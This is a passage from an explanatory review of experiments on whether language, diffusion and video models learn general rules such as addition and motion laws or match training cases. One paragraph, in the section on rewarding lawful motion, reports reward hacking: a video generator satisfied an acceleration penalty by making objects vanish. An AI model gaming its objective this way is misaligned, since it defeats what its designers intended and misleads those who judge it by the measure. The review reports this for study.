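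The addition task had 10,000 possible sums, arranged in a grid of 100 by 100. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on a random 70% of the sums, and it answered the rest correctly. They then started again from the original GPT-2 and held back a square of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The model trained on more than 95% of the grid, and every number still appeared in many training sums. It answered correctly near the edges of the square but incorrectly in the middle.

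The hole appeared in all five tasks and at every position tested for the square. It also appeared with GPT-2-medium, which has 355 million weights. Balancing how often each number occurred in training did not remove it. The size of the square mattered more. With a side of 10, GPT-2 answered every sum correctly, leaving no hole, but its accuracy fell as the side grew to 20, 30 and 40. GPT-2-medium generally did better than GPT-2 on the larger squares and worse on the smallest.

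A larger table didn't remove the hole either. Hu and colleagues extended the numbers to 499, which gave 25 times as many sums, but they also increased the square's side from 20 to 100. At the centre of the larger square, one of the numbers has to change by 51 to reach a training sum, compared with 11 in the original. Keeping the side at 20 would have been a better test of whether more data helps.

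Blending neighbours could have filled this hole, as it could in the collision task. The sum 47+48 lies midway between 27+48 and 67+48, which are both in the training data, and the average of their answers is 95. But a language model picks its answer from a vocabulary of separate symbols, and the training objective doesn't encode that 95 lies between 94 and 96. The scoring is also stricter than in the video experiments. Answers of 94 and 12 are marked equally wrong, so the accuracy doesn't show how far off GPT-2's answers were.

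### Numbers as single symbols

Language models receive text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that each have an entry in the model's vocabulary. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) finds that every whole number up to 521 has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 therefore receives 47 as one symbol, with no sign that it contains a 4 and a 7. Under the random split, GPT-2 still correctly answered thousands of sums that were missing from its fine-tuning data, so the post's conclusion that such a model has to memorise its sums is too strong.

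Removing the square leaves enough information to work out how to add. The training data still contain 27+68 = 95, for example, and many other cases where raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the answer. A network that had learned this pattern could use it to answer 47+48.

The test is less fair to a network that adds by columns. All 100 sums with a 4 in the tens place of both numbers are inside the removed square. GPT-2 would have to infer the digits hidden in its tokens and then add 4 and 4 in the tens column without having seen that pair there in training. Its failure shows which solution training tends to produce under these conditions, but is weaker evidence about what a transformer could learn from numbers written as digits.

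### Writing out the steps

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out column addition in a scratchpad before giving the answer. Accuracy rose sharply for squares with sides of 20 or more and changed little as the square grew. The wrong answers formed triangles instead of a single hole, and the triangles' long edges ran along the line where a column starts to produce a carry.

One of these triangles contains 47+48, the earlier example, which needs 4+4+1 in the tens column. No training sum has that step in its tens column, because every sum of two numbers in the forties falls inside the removed square. The step can't occur in the units column either, since nothing carries into it. The model got 42+43 right, which needs only 4+4 in the tens column, and that step does occur in the units column of training sums such as 14+24. So the model could move a step from one column to another, but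 it couldn't work out 4+4+1 from 4+4.

The larger triangle contains 57+58, which needs 5+5+1 in the tens column, a step that is also missing from every column of the training sums. Hu and colleagues add that no training sum has 5+5 in the tens column with a carry into the hundreds. This second reason also applies to sums such as 52+53, which need only 5+5. If the triangle covers every sum of 100 or more, as its edge suggests, the model failed on 52+53 too, although its training included 5+5 in the units column with a carry into the tens.

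The model now copies single steps instead of whole sums, but a few missing steps can still cause many errors. Removing the square with a side of 20 eliminates every instance of the steps 4+4+1, 4+5+1, 5+4+1 and 5+5+1. These are 4 of the 200 facts of column addition, but 180 of the 441 sums in the square depend on them.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the model succeeds when every step has appeared in training and fails otherwise. The results for the smallest square, with a side of 10, don't quite fit this conclusion. Every step still occurs somewhere in training, yet models with a scratchpad did worse than models that answered directly. One possible reason is that 4+4+1 remains in only 20 training sums, which may be too few to learn it reliably.

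### Matching parts of a calculation

The scratchpad result agrees with an earlier proposal in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) that language models solve multi-step problems by matching parts of calculations from training. *Faith and Fate* represents a calculation as a graph, with arrows from the numbers used at each step to the result they produce. To multiply 7 by 49, one works out 7×9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7×4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34. The subgraph for 34 includes all the earlier results that went into it. The same subgraph occurs in 7×149, so a model trained on that problem could reproduce this part of 7×49 without a general method for multiplication.

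To test the idea on multiplication and on a puzzle about choosing numbers from a list, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the subgraphs in a model's written calculations appeared in its training data. In both tasks, subgraphs from correctly answered problems had appeared in training much more often than those from wrongly answered ones.

This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge for models that write out their steps. If some calculations are both common in training and easy, a model that followed the rule imperfectly would show the same pattern. The triangles are better evidence because Hu and colleagues removed particular steps from the training data, and the failures appeared where those steps were needed.

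*Faith and Fate* also describes how errors build up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. A drop in accuracy on larger problems could therefore come from occasional slips in applying the right rule. But the written steps don't always produce the answer. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from their training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error.

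### Larger and pretrained models

Hu and colleagues next trained Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, from scratch on base-9 addition. With numbers below 100, it got 30.2% of the sums in the removed square right, compared with 92% when the held-out sums were chosen at random. They then extended the table to numbers below 700 and removed a square of side 140. The model reached 100% on the random split but still failed on a large part of the square.

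Its errors usually occurred when both numbers began with 4. For 400+400, which is 800 in both base 9 and base 10, it answered 500. It also answered 501, 502 and 503 when the second number was 401, 402 and 403. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to confusion with nearby sums, such as 400+388, which the model got right.

The position of the square suggests a more specific cause. The base-9 numbers from 400 to 488 are 324 to 404 in ordinary notation, and the square covers 280 to 420, so it contains every sum in which both numbers begin with 4 in base 9. In the four wrong answers, only the first digit is wrong. This is the error to expect from a model that handles each digit position separately and was never trained on 4+4 in the first position. Like the models with a scratchpad, this model seems to reuse pieces smaller than whole sums, although it wrote no steps.

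Pretraining can apparently make up for sums missing from the fine-tuning data. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition, they found no obvious hole in its accuracy around the removed sums. The hole returned when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I. In base 9, a column gives the same result as in ordinary addition unless its total reaches 9, so the model can reuse what it learned in pretraining, such as that 4+4 is 8, but it has had little chance to learn that E+E is I.

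On longer sums, the fine-tuned model with ordinary digits got 91.9% right with four digits, 74.1% with five and 51.5% with six. Hu and colleagues take the decline as evidence that it hadn't learned a general rule, though a model that copied whole sums would have got almost none of these right.

The result for GPT-3.5, a much stronger OpenAI model, is harder to describe as case matching. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base-9 addition with numbers below 700 and removed a square with a side of 300, or 18.5% of the table. The model still answered 97.5% of the sums in the square correctly, compared with 99.98% of held-out sums under a random split. They note that the errors cluster in a small region and conclude that the model is case-based. Even a small drop in accuracy meets their definition, but the size of the drop also matters.

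In about 65% of the sums in that square, both numbers begin with 3, 4 or 5, and the fine-tuning data contain no such sums. If the model had needed to learn each pair of first digits separately, it could have scored at most about 35%. It generalised far beyond its fine-tuning examples, probably with help from what it had learned about ordinary addition.

These models also use different tokens from GPT-2. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, while GPT-3.5 has a token for every string of up to three digits. Llama-2-7B had a hole even though it received each digit separately, and GPT-3.5 mostly avoided one even though each number in its sums was a single token. So GPT-2's tokens may contribute to its failure, but they aren't the only cause of holes.

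Similar examples also matter when they are in the prompt. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ten solved base-9 sums, five random and five that differed from the question in one digit. The similar examples contributed more to its accuracy than the random ones on all 14 questions tested. Hu and colleagues had selected questions on which solved examples helped greatly, so the result may not apply to sums that the model can already do.

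### A repetition with another kind of transformer

In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the removed-square test on modular addition and linear regression. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of OLMo-1B, an open language model, fell to nearly zero in the middle of the square. FANformer-1B, a similar model whose attention layers include sine and cosine functions, showed no obvious drop there in either task.

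Repeating functions suit both tasks, since the answers in modular addition repeat every 113 and the last digits of ordinary numbers repeat every 10. The comparison suggests that the hole depends on the network's inductive bias as well as on the missing data. Dong and colleagues conclude that FANformer tends more strongly to learn rules. But as the collision experiments showed, filling a hole inside the table is weaker evidence for a rule than giving correct answers beyond it.

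### Rules, partial clues or recall

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four pretrained language models that produce answers to short arithmetic problems. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

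Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. On the problem 226−68, for example, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such patterns. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

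Memorised answers seem an unlikely explanation, because that one neuron applies to about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000. It is less clear how combining such neurons differs from following an algorithm. If some neurons narrow the answer to between 150 and 159 and others favour numbers ending in 8, only 158 fits both. A fixed set of such neurons can give exact answers for sums that never appeared in training, at least within the range they cover.

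Later studies have found more structure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in a wide range of models, and argues that these are more than heuristics. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a group of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that adds plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The model represents numbers as positions on several circles, like hours on a clock. The result on each circle leaves the answer ambiguous, but the results together determine it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that three Llama 3 models use largely the same heuristics for sums written in symbols, words and computer code.

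This evidence puts the models between matching similar examples and learning a general rule, since they reuse pieces that apply to many sums but may not work for numbers of any size. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) warns that finding heuristics with its methods doesn't rule out exact calculation. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Llama 3 models, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

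Another approach is to change the rules of arithmetic. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) fine-tuned models on sums that followed altered rules, then tested them on word problems. The models were generally more than 80% accurate under the altered rules, although their fine-tuning had included no word problems. This suggests that they turn a story into an arithmetic problem before solving it. It doesn't show how they solve the arithmetic, because a table of memorised answers would carry over to word problems just as well.

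### Longer numbers

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) tested models on adding numbers longer than those in training. The models were nearly perfect up to the training length, but accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six methods from earlier research often extended the range, but none removed the sharp drop.

Occasional slips wouldn't explain such a drop, since one more digit adds only one more step. But the failure may be specific to length. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, attributes it to factors such as how transformers encode each token's position. Tokenisation may also contribute. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), accuracy collapsed at four digits, where GPT-2's vocabulary starts to split numbers irregularly.

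Barman and colleagues also doubt that passing such tests could ever prove that a model has learned addition. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke about a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and quus. Similarly, a network that gets the sums inside the square wrong still fits its training data perfectly, because the data include none of those sums. A network that gets them right may still fail elsewhere, so success in one region supports a rule only for inputs like those tested.

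### Beyond the nearest case

Gray designed a task in which the nearest training case always has the wrong answer. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1. Its next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and otherwise 0. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and changing any one cell reverses the answer. Gray hid the answer for one pattern, so the patterns closest to it all had the opposite answer. Small transformers recovered the hidden answer in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns they had failed on at first.

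The training data did contain indirect evidence about the hidden pattern, because a wrong prediction for it caused errors at later time steps, where training could correct them. In a related task, networks that predicted only one step ahead never learned the hidden answers. The removed square provides no such evidence, because a wrong answer to 47+48 doesn't affect any other sum. Gray's result therefore shows that transformers aren't limited to matching similar examples, but it doesn't contradict Hu and colleagues' finding of holes.

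The AI proofs of open mathematical problems that OpenAI posted in October 2026 also count against the view that models only match cases, if a case means a whole problem and its solution. An open problem has no published solution to copy, and the proof of a similar theorem will usually fail where the two problems differ. But many steps in a new proof may closely resemble steps in existing proofs, so the results are compatible with models that reuse small pieces and combine them very flexibly. They are also weak evidence about how a model adds two numbers without writing anything down, since a model that proves theorems through long written reasoning could still rely on partial clues for a quick sum.

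## What makes a network follow the rule instead

The networks that left holes in the addition table and the video models that changed the speed of unfamiliar balls all learned in the usual way, by fitting examples. Researchers have tried to get such networks to follow the rule by including more combinations in the training data, training for much longer, building part of the rule into the network, and spelling out the rule during training.

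### Covering more combinations

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues tested models on new combinations of familiar objects. They used PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulated world where objects fall, collide and tumble. Each video shows a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as a jar, a loose bar and a fixed bar, which makes 70 possible combinations. The models trained on 6, 30 or 60 of these combinations, with 100,000 videos of each, and then continued videos of ten combinations that none of them had seen. Every object starts at rest, so the models received only one opening frame. Ten people watched the results and judged, from first impressions, whether each video obeyed the laws of physics.

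| Weights in the model | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

When trained on six combinations, the large model handled familiar combinations almost perfectly but failed on two thirds of new ones. When trained on sixty, it failed on a tenth of new ones. A model a fifth of the size did nearly as well on familiar combinations but more than twice as badly on new ones, so size helped here, although it hadn't helped with unfamiliar speeds.

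The number of training videos rose along with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Kang and colleagues recommend adding combinations rather than video alone. The results for familiar groupings support this recommendation, since 600,000 videos were enough to bring the failure rate on those groupings down to 3%. All the models also trained for the same number of steps. A direct test would spread 600,000 videos over 60 combinations.

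A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. Going from 30 to 60 combinations nearly halved the rate of implausible videos but hardly changed how closely the new videos matched the simulator's. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as pixel errors fall, went from 27.1 to 27.3 decibels. On familiar combinations it was 32.4, which means roughly a third as much squared error. Some mismatches are understandable because a difference of one pixel can decide whether a ball fits through a gap, but familiar combinations contain such close calls too.

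The improvement could mean that the model learned how objects interact regardless of what else is in the scene, or only that it had more similar examples to match. Kang and colleagues chose the six combinations so that every pair of object types appeared together in at least one. That would have been enough for a model that had learned a general rule for each pair, but the actual model failed on most new combinations. Eight object types form 56 trios, and each combination contains four of those trios, so six combinations cover at most 24. With 60 combinations, a trio is missing from training only if all five combinations containing it are among the ten reserved for testing.

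By the last stage, the model had almost certainly seen every group of three objects from a "new" four-object combination. At least seven training combinations also differed from the new one by a single object, compared with an average of at most 1.5 when there were six combinations in training.

This improvement could come from denser training cases, or from the model learning more general interactions because the variety rules out shortcuts, much as Park and colleagues' third group of circles gave their model a counterexample to "blue circles are large". The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the remaining failures suggest that what the large model learned was not very general. In some videos a grey ball disappears, a rigid bar breaks on contact and then mends itself, or a ball passes through a bar.

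Results were similarly mixed in simpler scenes. One model was trained on some videos where a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still, and others where the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. It correctly continued videos in which both moved at once. Another model was trained on videos of two balls colliding and an equal number of a red ball bouncing off a wall. It correctly combined the two events when the balls collided near a wall.

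When the bounce videos contained no red ball, the joining sometimes failed and the red ball vanished after the collision. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched the scene to training clips without a red ball. A model that had learned that objects persist would have kept the ball. This model seems to have reused a whole event, including the objects in it, instead of a relation between a wall and anything that hits it. GPT-2 with a scratchpad had a similar problem with column facts that were missing from its training. In both cases, wider coverage helps because fewer pieces are missing, even if the pieces don't become more general.

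### Training long after memorisation

Some networks learn a rule long after they have memorised their training data. At first they answer every training question correctly and nearly all others wrongly. After many more rounds of training, they start to get the others right too, often suddenly. Power and colleagues reported this effect, now known as grokking, in 2022 in small networks learning modular arithmetic.

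Later studies, which Hu and colleagues summarise, looked inside such networks and found that the networks represent numbers as angles. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

A network can do this with the sines and cosines of the two angles, using the identities

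cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270 and 150 degrees, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is 60 degrees.

With one circle, neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart. If the network adds modulo 23, neighbours are less than 16 degrees apart. A score based on the cosine of the angle between a candidate and the true sum is then 1 for the right answer and 0.96 for its neighbours. Networks solve this by using several circles at once, with the numbers going round some faster than others. If there are four circles, and counting from 0 to 23 goes round them 1, 3, 7 and 9 times, the right answer scores 4 in total, its neighbours score 0.53, and no wrong answer scores more than 1.23.

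This method is a rule because it works for any two numbers on the circles, whether or not training included a similar pair. But the network has to learn each number's position from examples, so a number that never appeared in training would have no learned position. Modular addition also has no larger numbers to extrapolate to. Grokking therefore shows that a network can learn to combine familiar numbers in new pairs, which is combinatorial generalisation.

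Hu and colleagues tested whether a network still finds this rule when the missing pairs form a block. They copied the settings of an earlier grokking study, using a one-layer transformer and sums modulo 59. With a random 80% of the pairs in training, the network got all the others right. They then removed a square with a side of 16, about 8% of the table, and trained on the rest. Accuracy inside the square rose after the network had memorised its training data, but a hole of wrong answers remained across five runs.

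The circle method would leave no hole, since it handles 29 + 30 the same way as any other pair. So these networks hadn't fully adopted it, even though they had more training data than the ones that succeeded. Grokking evidently depends on which examples are missing as well as how many.

Part of the contrast may come from losing mirrored pairs. In an ordinary random split, a network tested on 30 + 45 has usually seen 45 + 30 in training, whereas removing the square takes out both orders. Hu and colleagues also stopped training after 20,000 passes through the data. The delay before grokking varies with the set-up, so they can't rule out that the network would have learned to answer the removed sums correctly with more training.

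### A diffusion model that adds

The grokking results above come from networks that choose an answer from a list. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of rule in a model that draws its answer. They numbered the letters A to W from 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two handwritten letters and a patch of random noise, and had to turn the noise into a picture of the letter for their sum modulo 23. For T and H, the sum is 19 + 7 = 26, which is 3 modulo 23, so the correct picture is a D.

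The model trained on 90% of the pairs. Both orders of a pair went into the same set, so no test pair had its mirror image in training. When each letter always had the same picture, the model first memorised the training pairs and much later went from almost no correct answers on the test pairs to nearly all.

Both the network's answers and its internal activity are evidence that it had learned the rule. The attention layer, where the model combines information from the different pictures, mostly represented each letter on four circles that go round 1, 3, 7 and 9 times. The next layer contained products of sines and cosines with the signs and pairings that the two identities require. The identities accounted for 87% to 96% of the variation in the activity that Kim and colleagues linked to the sum on each circle.

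Varied handwriting made the task harder. With 256 pictures of each letter, the standard one-layer design only memorised its training examples, even when it was made wider. It reached 94% accuracy on new pairs when an extra layer, placed before the attention layer, grouped different pictures of the same letter together. A standard two-layer design also worked. This suggests that a network needs to reduce its inputs to a few quantities before it can apply a simple relation to them.

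The arithmetic happened early in the denoising process. Kim and colleagues replaced the partly denoised answer with an equally noisy picture of a wrong letter. Near the start, the model could still change it to the right one, but from the 20th of 50 steps onwards it only cleaned up the wrong letter. The circular structure inside the network broke down at about the same time. If a video model works in a similar way, it would settle on a ball's motion well before the frames look sharp.

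These experiments show that a diffusion model's training doesn't limit it to matching cases. An ideal denoiser's output is undefined for a pair of letters missing from training, and here the network's inductive bias produced the right answer. But the experiments held out a tenth of the pairs, as in earlier grokking work, so most test pairs were close to training pairs in the table. They don't show whether the model would still give the right answers if a large square block of the table were held out. The model had also seen every letter many times, while the video models in the speed experiments had to predict the motion of balls at speeds that never appeared in training.

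### Building the equations into the model

A network can also follow a rule because its designers built the rule into it. *Learning How the World Evolves*, published in August 2026, describes one such video model, Latent Dynamics Reasoning. It computes each new frame from the ones before it, which the diffusion models don't do.

The model first reduces each of the three opening frames to a short list of coordinates. A convolutional network detects features in the picture, and the model keeps only where each feature is centred and how far it spreads. For a single ball, this list, s, roughly amounts to the ball's position and size. The difference between two successive lists is a velocity, v, and the difference between two successive velocities is an acceleration, a. The opening frames provide two velocities and one acceleration. For each later frame t, the model then computes

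aₜ₋₂ = aₜ₋₃ + f(vₜ₋₃, sₜ₋₃)

vₜ₋₁ = vₜ₋₂ + aₜ₋₂

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁

where f is a small network that predicts the change in acceleration. It is the only trained part of these equations. A decoder draws each new frame by shifting and stretching the last opening frame to fit the new coordinates.

A ball at positions 1, 3 and 5 has velocities of 2 and 2 and no acceleration, so if f always outputs zero, the equations predict 7, 9 and 11 as its next positions. A ball that has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units has velocities of 1 and 3 and an acceleration of 2, so with the same f they predict distances of 9 and 16 next. The equations therefore predict constant-velocity and constant-acceleration motion correctly at any speed, before f has learned anything.

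The researchers compared the model with a diffusion transformer like those of Kang and colleagues on five tasks in the same kind of simulator. The first three were uniform motion, the parabola and the collision. In the fourth, a ball bounced on the ground, and in the fifth, a ball moved while steadily growing or shrinking. Training speeds ran from 1 to 4, and test speeds outside that range went as low as 0.05 and as high as 6. The table shows the average error in the balls' positions.

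| Task | Diffusion model, inside the range | Diffusion model, outside | Latent Dynamics Reasoning, inside | Latent Dynamics Reasoning, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform motion | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Parabola | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Growing or shrinking | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Collision | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| Bouncing | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
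| Average | 0.069 | 0.369 | 0.044 | 0.057 |

The new model barely got worse outside the training range, but it had little to learn in the first three tasks. Acceleration doesn't change when a ball moves, falls or grows at a steady rate, so the correct output of f is close to zero throughout. The researchers describe these simpler parts of the motion as "measured rather than learned". The extrapolation-association model of human learning also has straight-line extrapolation built in.

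Collisions and bounces are a better test of what the model learned, because the velocity changes suddenly and f has to produce the change. In the first three tasks, the diffusion model's error grew, on average, more than 60 times as much as the new model's outside the training range. In collisions and bounces, it grew about 7 times as much. That is still a large advantage, and f must have learned something useful about impacts at unfamiliar speeds. But the built-in equations also compute the balls' motion correctly before and after the impact, so the factor of 7 doesn't measure f alone.

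None of the five tasks has an acceleration that keeps changing smoothly, like that of a ball on a spring. For that ball, f would have to produce a change in acceleration proportional to velocity. But f ends in a function that limits its output to between −1 and 1, and nothing in the design guarantees that f would continue the right trend at higher velocities. Such a task would show much more clearly whether the model can learn a law of motion that its designers didn't supply.

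The model had to learn, from pixels alone, coordinates in which motion looks simple. To test how much this mattered, the researchers kept the equations but replaced the coordinates with the kind of latent that the diffusion model uses. With these latents, the average error rose from 0.062 inside the training range to 0.151 outside it. One likely reason is that each number in such a latent describes a small area of the picture. The number changes when a ball enters that area and changes back when the ball leaves, so continuing its recent trend doesn't move the ball steadily across the picture.

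Removing the equations increased the error more, from 0.104 to 0.273. This version kept the model's coordinates, but a network predicted the next change in them directly. When the researchers trained it on all five tasks together, it failed even inside the training range, and sometimes predicted that a horizontally moving ball would move downwards as if it were falling. The full model, trained on the same five tasks, had errors of 0.050 inside the range and 0.068 outside.

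Some of the model's generality comes from its decoder, which draws each frame by warping an opening frame. After training only on red balls moving right, the model correctly moved a blue square to the left. Because it warps the opening frame, it has no easy way to replace the square with a familiar ball, as the diffusion models did in the feature-conflict tests. It may also be unable to show an object changing colour. The researchers add that a few coordinates may not be enough to describe richer scenes.

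These numbers come from one training run of each model, so they don't show how much the results would vary by chance. The diffusion model also trained for only 10,000 to 20,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in Kang and colleagues' experiments, though it failed outside the range there too. With training on all five tasks, the diffusion model's extra error outside the range was 28 times the new model's with pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, but only 5 times with pictures of 128 by 128. The new model seems to do better outside the range, but the size of its advantage is much less certain.

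### Structure that doesn't match the law

Structure helps with extrapolation only if it fits the law in question. Nzoyem and Comi (2026), in *Render, Don't Decode*, published in May, describe NOVA, a video model with a very different structure. It represents each frame as the weights of a tiny network that takes a position in the picture and outputs the colour there. One set of weights, shared by all videos, describes the background, and each frame has its own adjustments, z. The next frame's adjustments are

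zₜ₊₁ = A(zₜ) + B(uₜ)

where A and B are trained networks and uₜ is a list of four numbers that describes the motion. During training, another network works out uₜ from two successive frames. To generate a new video, the model has to predict uₜ from what it has produced so far.

This design separates what an object looks like from how it moves. When Nzoyem and Comi inserted the motion numbers from one collision video into another, the balls kept their sizes and colours but followed the paths from the first video. Those paths did not suit the balls' masses, so the collisions violated conservation of momentum. The equation for z does not prevent this, because any physical law has to come from the network that predicts uₜ.

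On collisions with unfamiliar sizes and speeds, NOVA's mean squared error in position was 0.125, compared with 0.026 inside the training range. Its error in momentum was about 7 times as large. A version that fed z and u into one network instead of keeping them separate had similar errors inside the range, but outside it, its position error was 0.097 and its momentum error was about half of NOVA's. So separating z and u made videos easy to edit but made the predicted physics somewhat less accurate at unfamiliar speeds. Nzoyem and Comi acknowledge that generalising outside the training range remains difficult, and think this is partly because NOVA can't use differential equations.

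Latent Dynamics Reasoning and NOVA both have an interpretable structure and separate appearance from motion. But only Latent Dynamics Reasoning has the step from velocity to position built in, and that step holds at every speed. NOVA has to learn it from examples, and its networks have the same problem outside the training range as other networks. The two papers measure errors differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

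### Writing the rule out

Designers can give a language model a rule as text. In the version Hu and colleagues call rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt contains a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model learns to work through the program one line at a time, copying the line, writing down the current values of the variables, and then executing it. An ordinary scratchpad shows the result of each step but not the instruction that produced it.

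The models were trained on numbers of one to five digits and tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right with this method and less than 40% with a scratchpad. GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of 12-digit sums right after training on only 100 examples, but it already had some ability to add long numbers and could answer 46.2% of 15-digit sums without writing any steps. The method also beat the scratchpad on base-9 addition and on a task of joining the last letters of words.

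In one scratchpad answer to 496943 + 2382, the model began by adding 4 and 2 when it should have added 3 and 2. It could add single digits but took one from the wrong place. The program avoids this by removing the last digit from each list as it goes, so the next digit to add is always at the end. Every step the model needs then looks the same, however long the numbers are.

One operation still depends on length. To remove a digit, the model has to copy out the rest of the list, which may be longer than any list in its training. Hu and colleagues found that the remaining errors occurred in this step. The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes dropped an extra digit while copying, more often with longer numbers.

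Quoting the program mattered more than having it in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues removed the program from the prompt but still trained the model to quote each line as it worked, performance hardly changed and sometimes improved. Performance fell sharply when they kept the program but removed the quotations. Quoting each line puts the instruction right next to the step that carries it out, so the model doesn't have to find it far back in the text.

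Hu and colleagues call a model rule-based if it needs only a small, fixed set of steps, and this one comes close. But it learned to apply a rule that people supplied, as in Latent Dynamics Reasoning, rather than working one out from examples of sums. How easily a network can do that seems to depend on its earlier training. With the same 100 examples, davinci-002, an older and weaker OpenAI model, extended the method only to about eight digits.

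### Rewarding motion that obeys the law

A video model can't write out the steps of a program, but training can penalise motion that breaks a physical law. Le, Zhu and colleagues tried this in *What about gravity in video generation?* (December 2025), using a method called NewtonRewards. They started with OpenSora, an open video generator, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 simulated videos of objects falling, flying through the air, or sliding up or down a ramp, all with constant acceleration. They then trained it further with two penalties calculated automatically from the videos it generated.

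The first penalty uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. If φₜ is the flow at frame t, constant acceleration means that

φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁ = 0

Flows of 2, 4 and 6 satisfy this condition, since 6 − 8 + 2 = 0, but flows of 2, 4 and 9 do not, since 9 − 8 + 2 = 3. Flow stands for velocity, so this quantity is the change in acceleration, which is what f predicts in Latent Dynamics Reasoning. That method starts from zero change and trains a network to add exceptions, while in the other method, training pushes an ordinary generator towards zero change.

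The equation also holds if nothing moves. When Le and colleagues used this penalty alone, objects began to vanish from the videos, because a missing object has no flow. This is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure without doing what its designers wanted. The measured error in acceleration fell by 24%, more than with the complete method, so judging by that error alone would have favoured the worse videos.

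The formula may even penalise an object that moves correctly more than one that vanishes. It suggests that the penalty compares the flow at fixed points in the picture, where the flow changes abruptly whenever a moving object arrives or leaves. If so, the correctly moving object would receive some penalty and the missing one would receive none.

The second penalty prevents objects from vanishing. It compares the generated video with the simulated one using V-JEPA 2, a network that summarises what a video shows. Le and colleagues call this conservation of mass, though it measures whether the objects keep their appearance. The table shows the errors with both penalties. The tests outside the training range used greater heights, faster motion, different ramp angles and altered friction.

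| Error | Inside the range, before | Inside the range, after | Outside the range, before | Outside the range, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.110 | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.121 |
| Velocity | 0.279 | 0.263 | 0.423 | 0.382 |
| Acceleration | 3.32 | 3.04 | 6.15 | 5.16 |

The penalties modestly reduced every error, including those under conditions absent from training. But after the extra training, the model still did worse outside the training range than it had previously done inside it. Its velocity error was 52% higher outside the range than inside before the penalties, and 45% higher after them. If the model had learned that acceleration is constant at every height and speed, that difference should have shrunk much more.

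The simulated videos already showed constant acceleration, so the penalty gave the model no new information about how objects move. It made errors in motion count for more relative to errors in appearance. That may be useful, since velocity had little influence in many of the feature-conflict tests. But training applied the penalty only at familiar heights and speeds, so it did not constrain the model's behaviour at others.

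## What video models encode inside when their output breaks the law

A video model that turns a slow ball into a fast one may not have encoded the ball's speed, or it may have encoded the speed and still generated a different motion. The videos would look the same in both cases, so researchers have searched the networks' internal activity for speed, direction and other physical quantities.

### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

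Each layer of a network turns a video into a long list of numbers, called its activity. A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a known quantity from this list, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If h is the list, the probe predicts

ŷ = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. For a quantity such as speed, the usual score on new videos is

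R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

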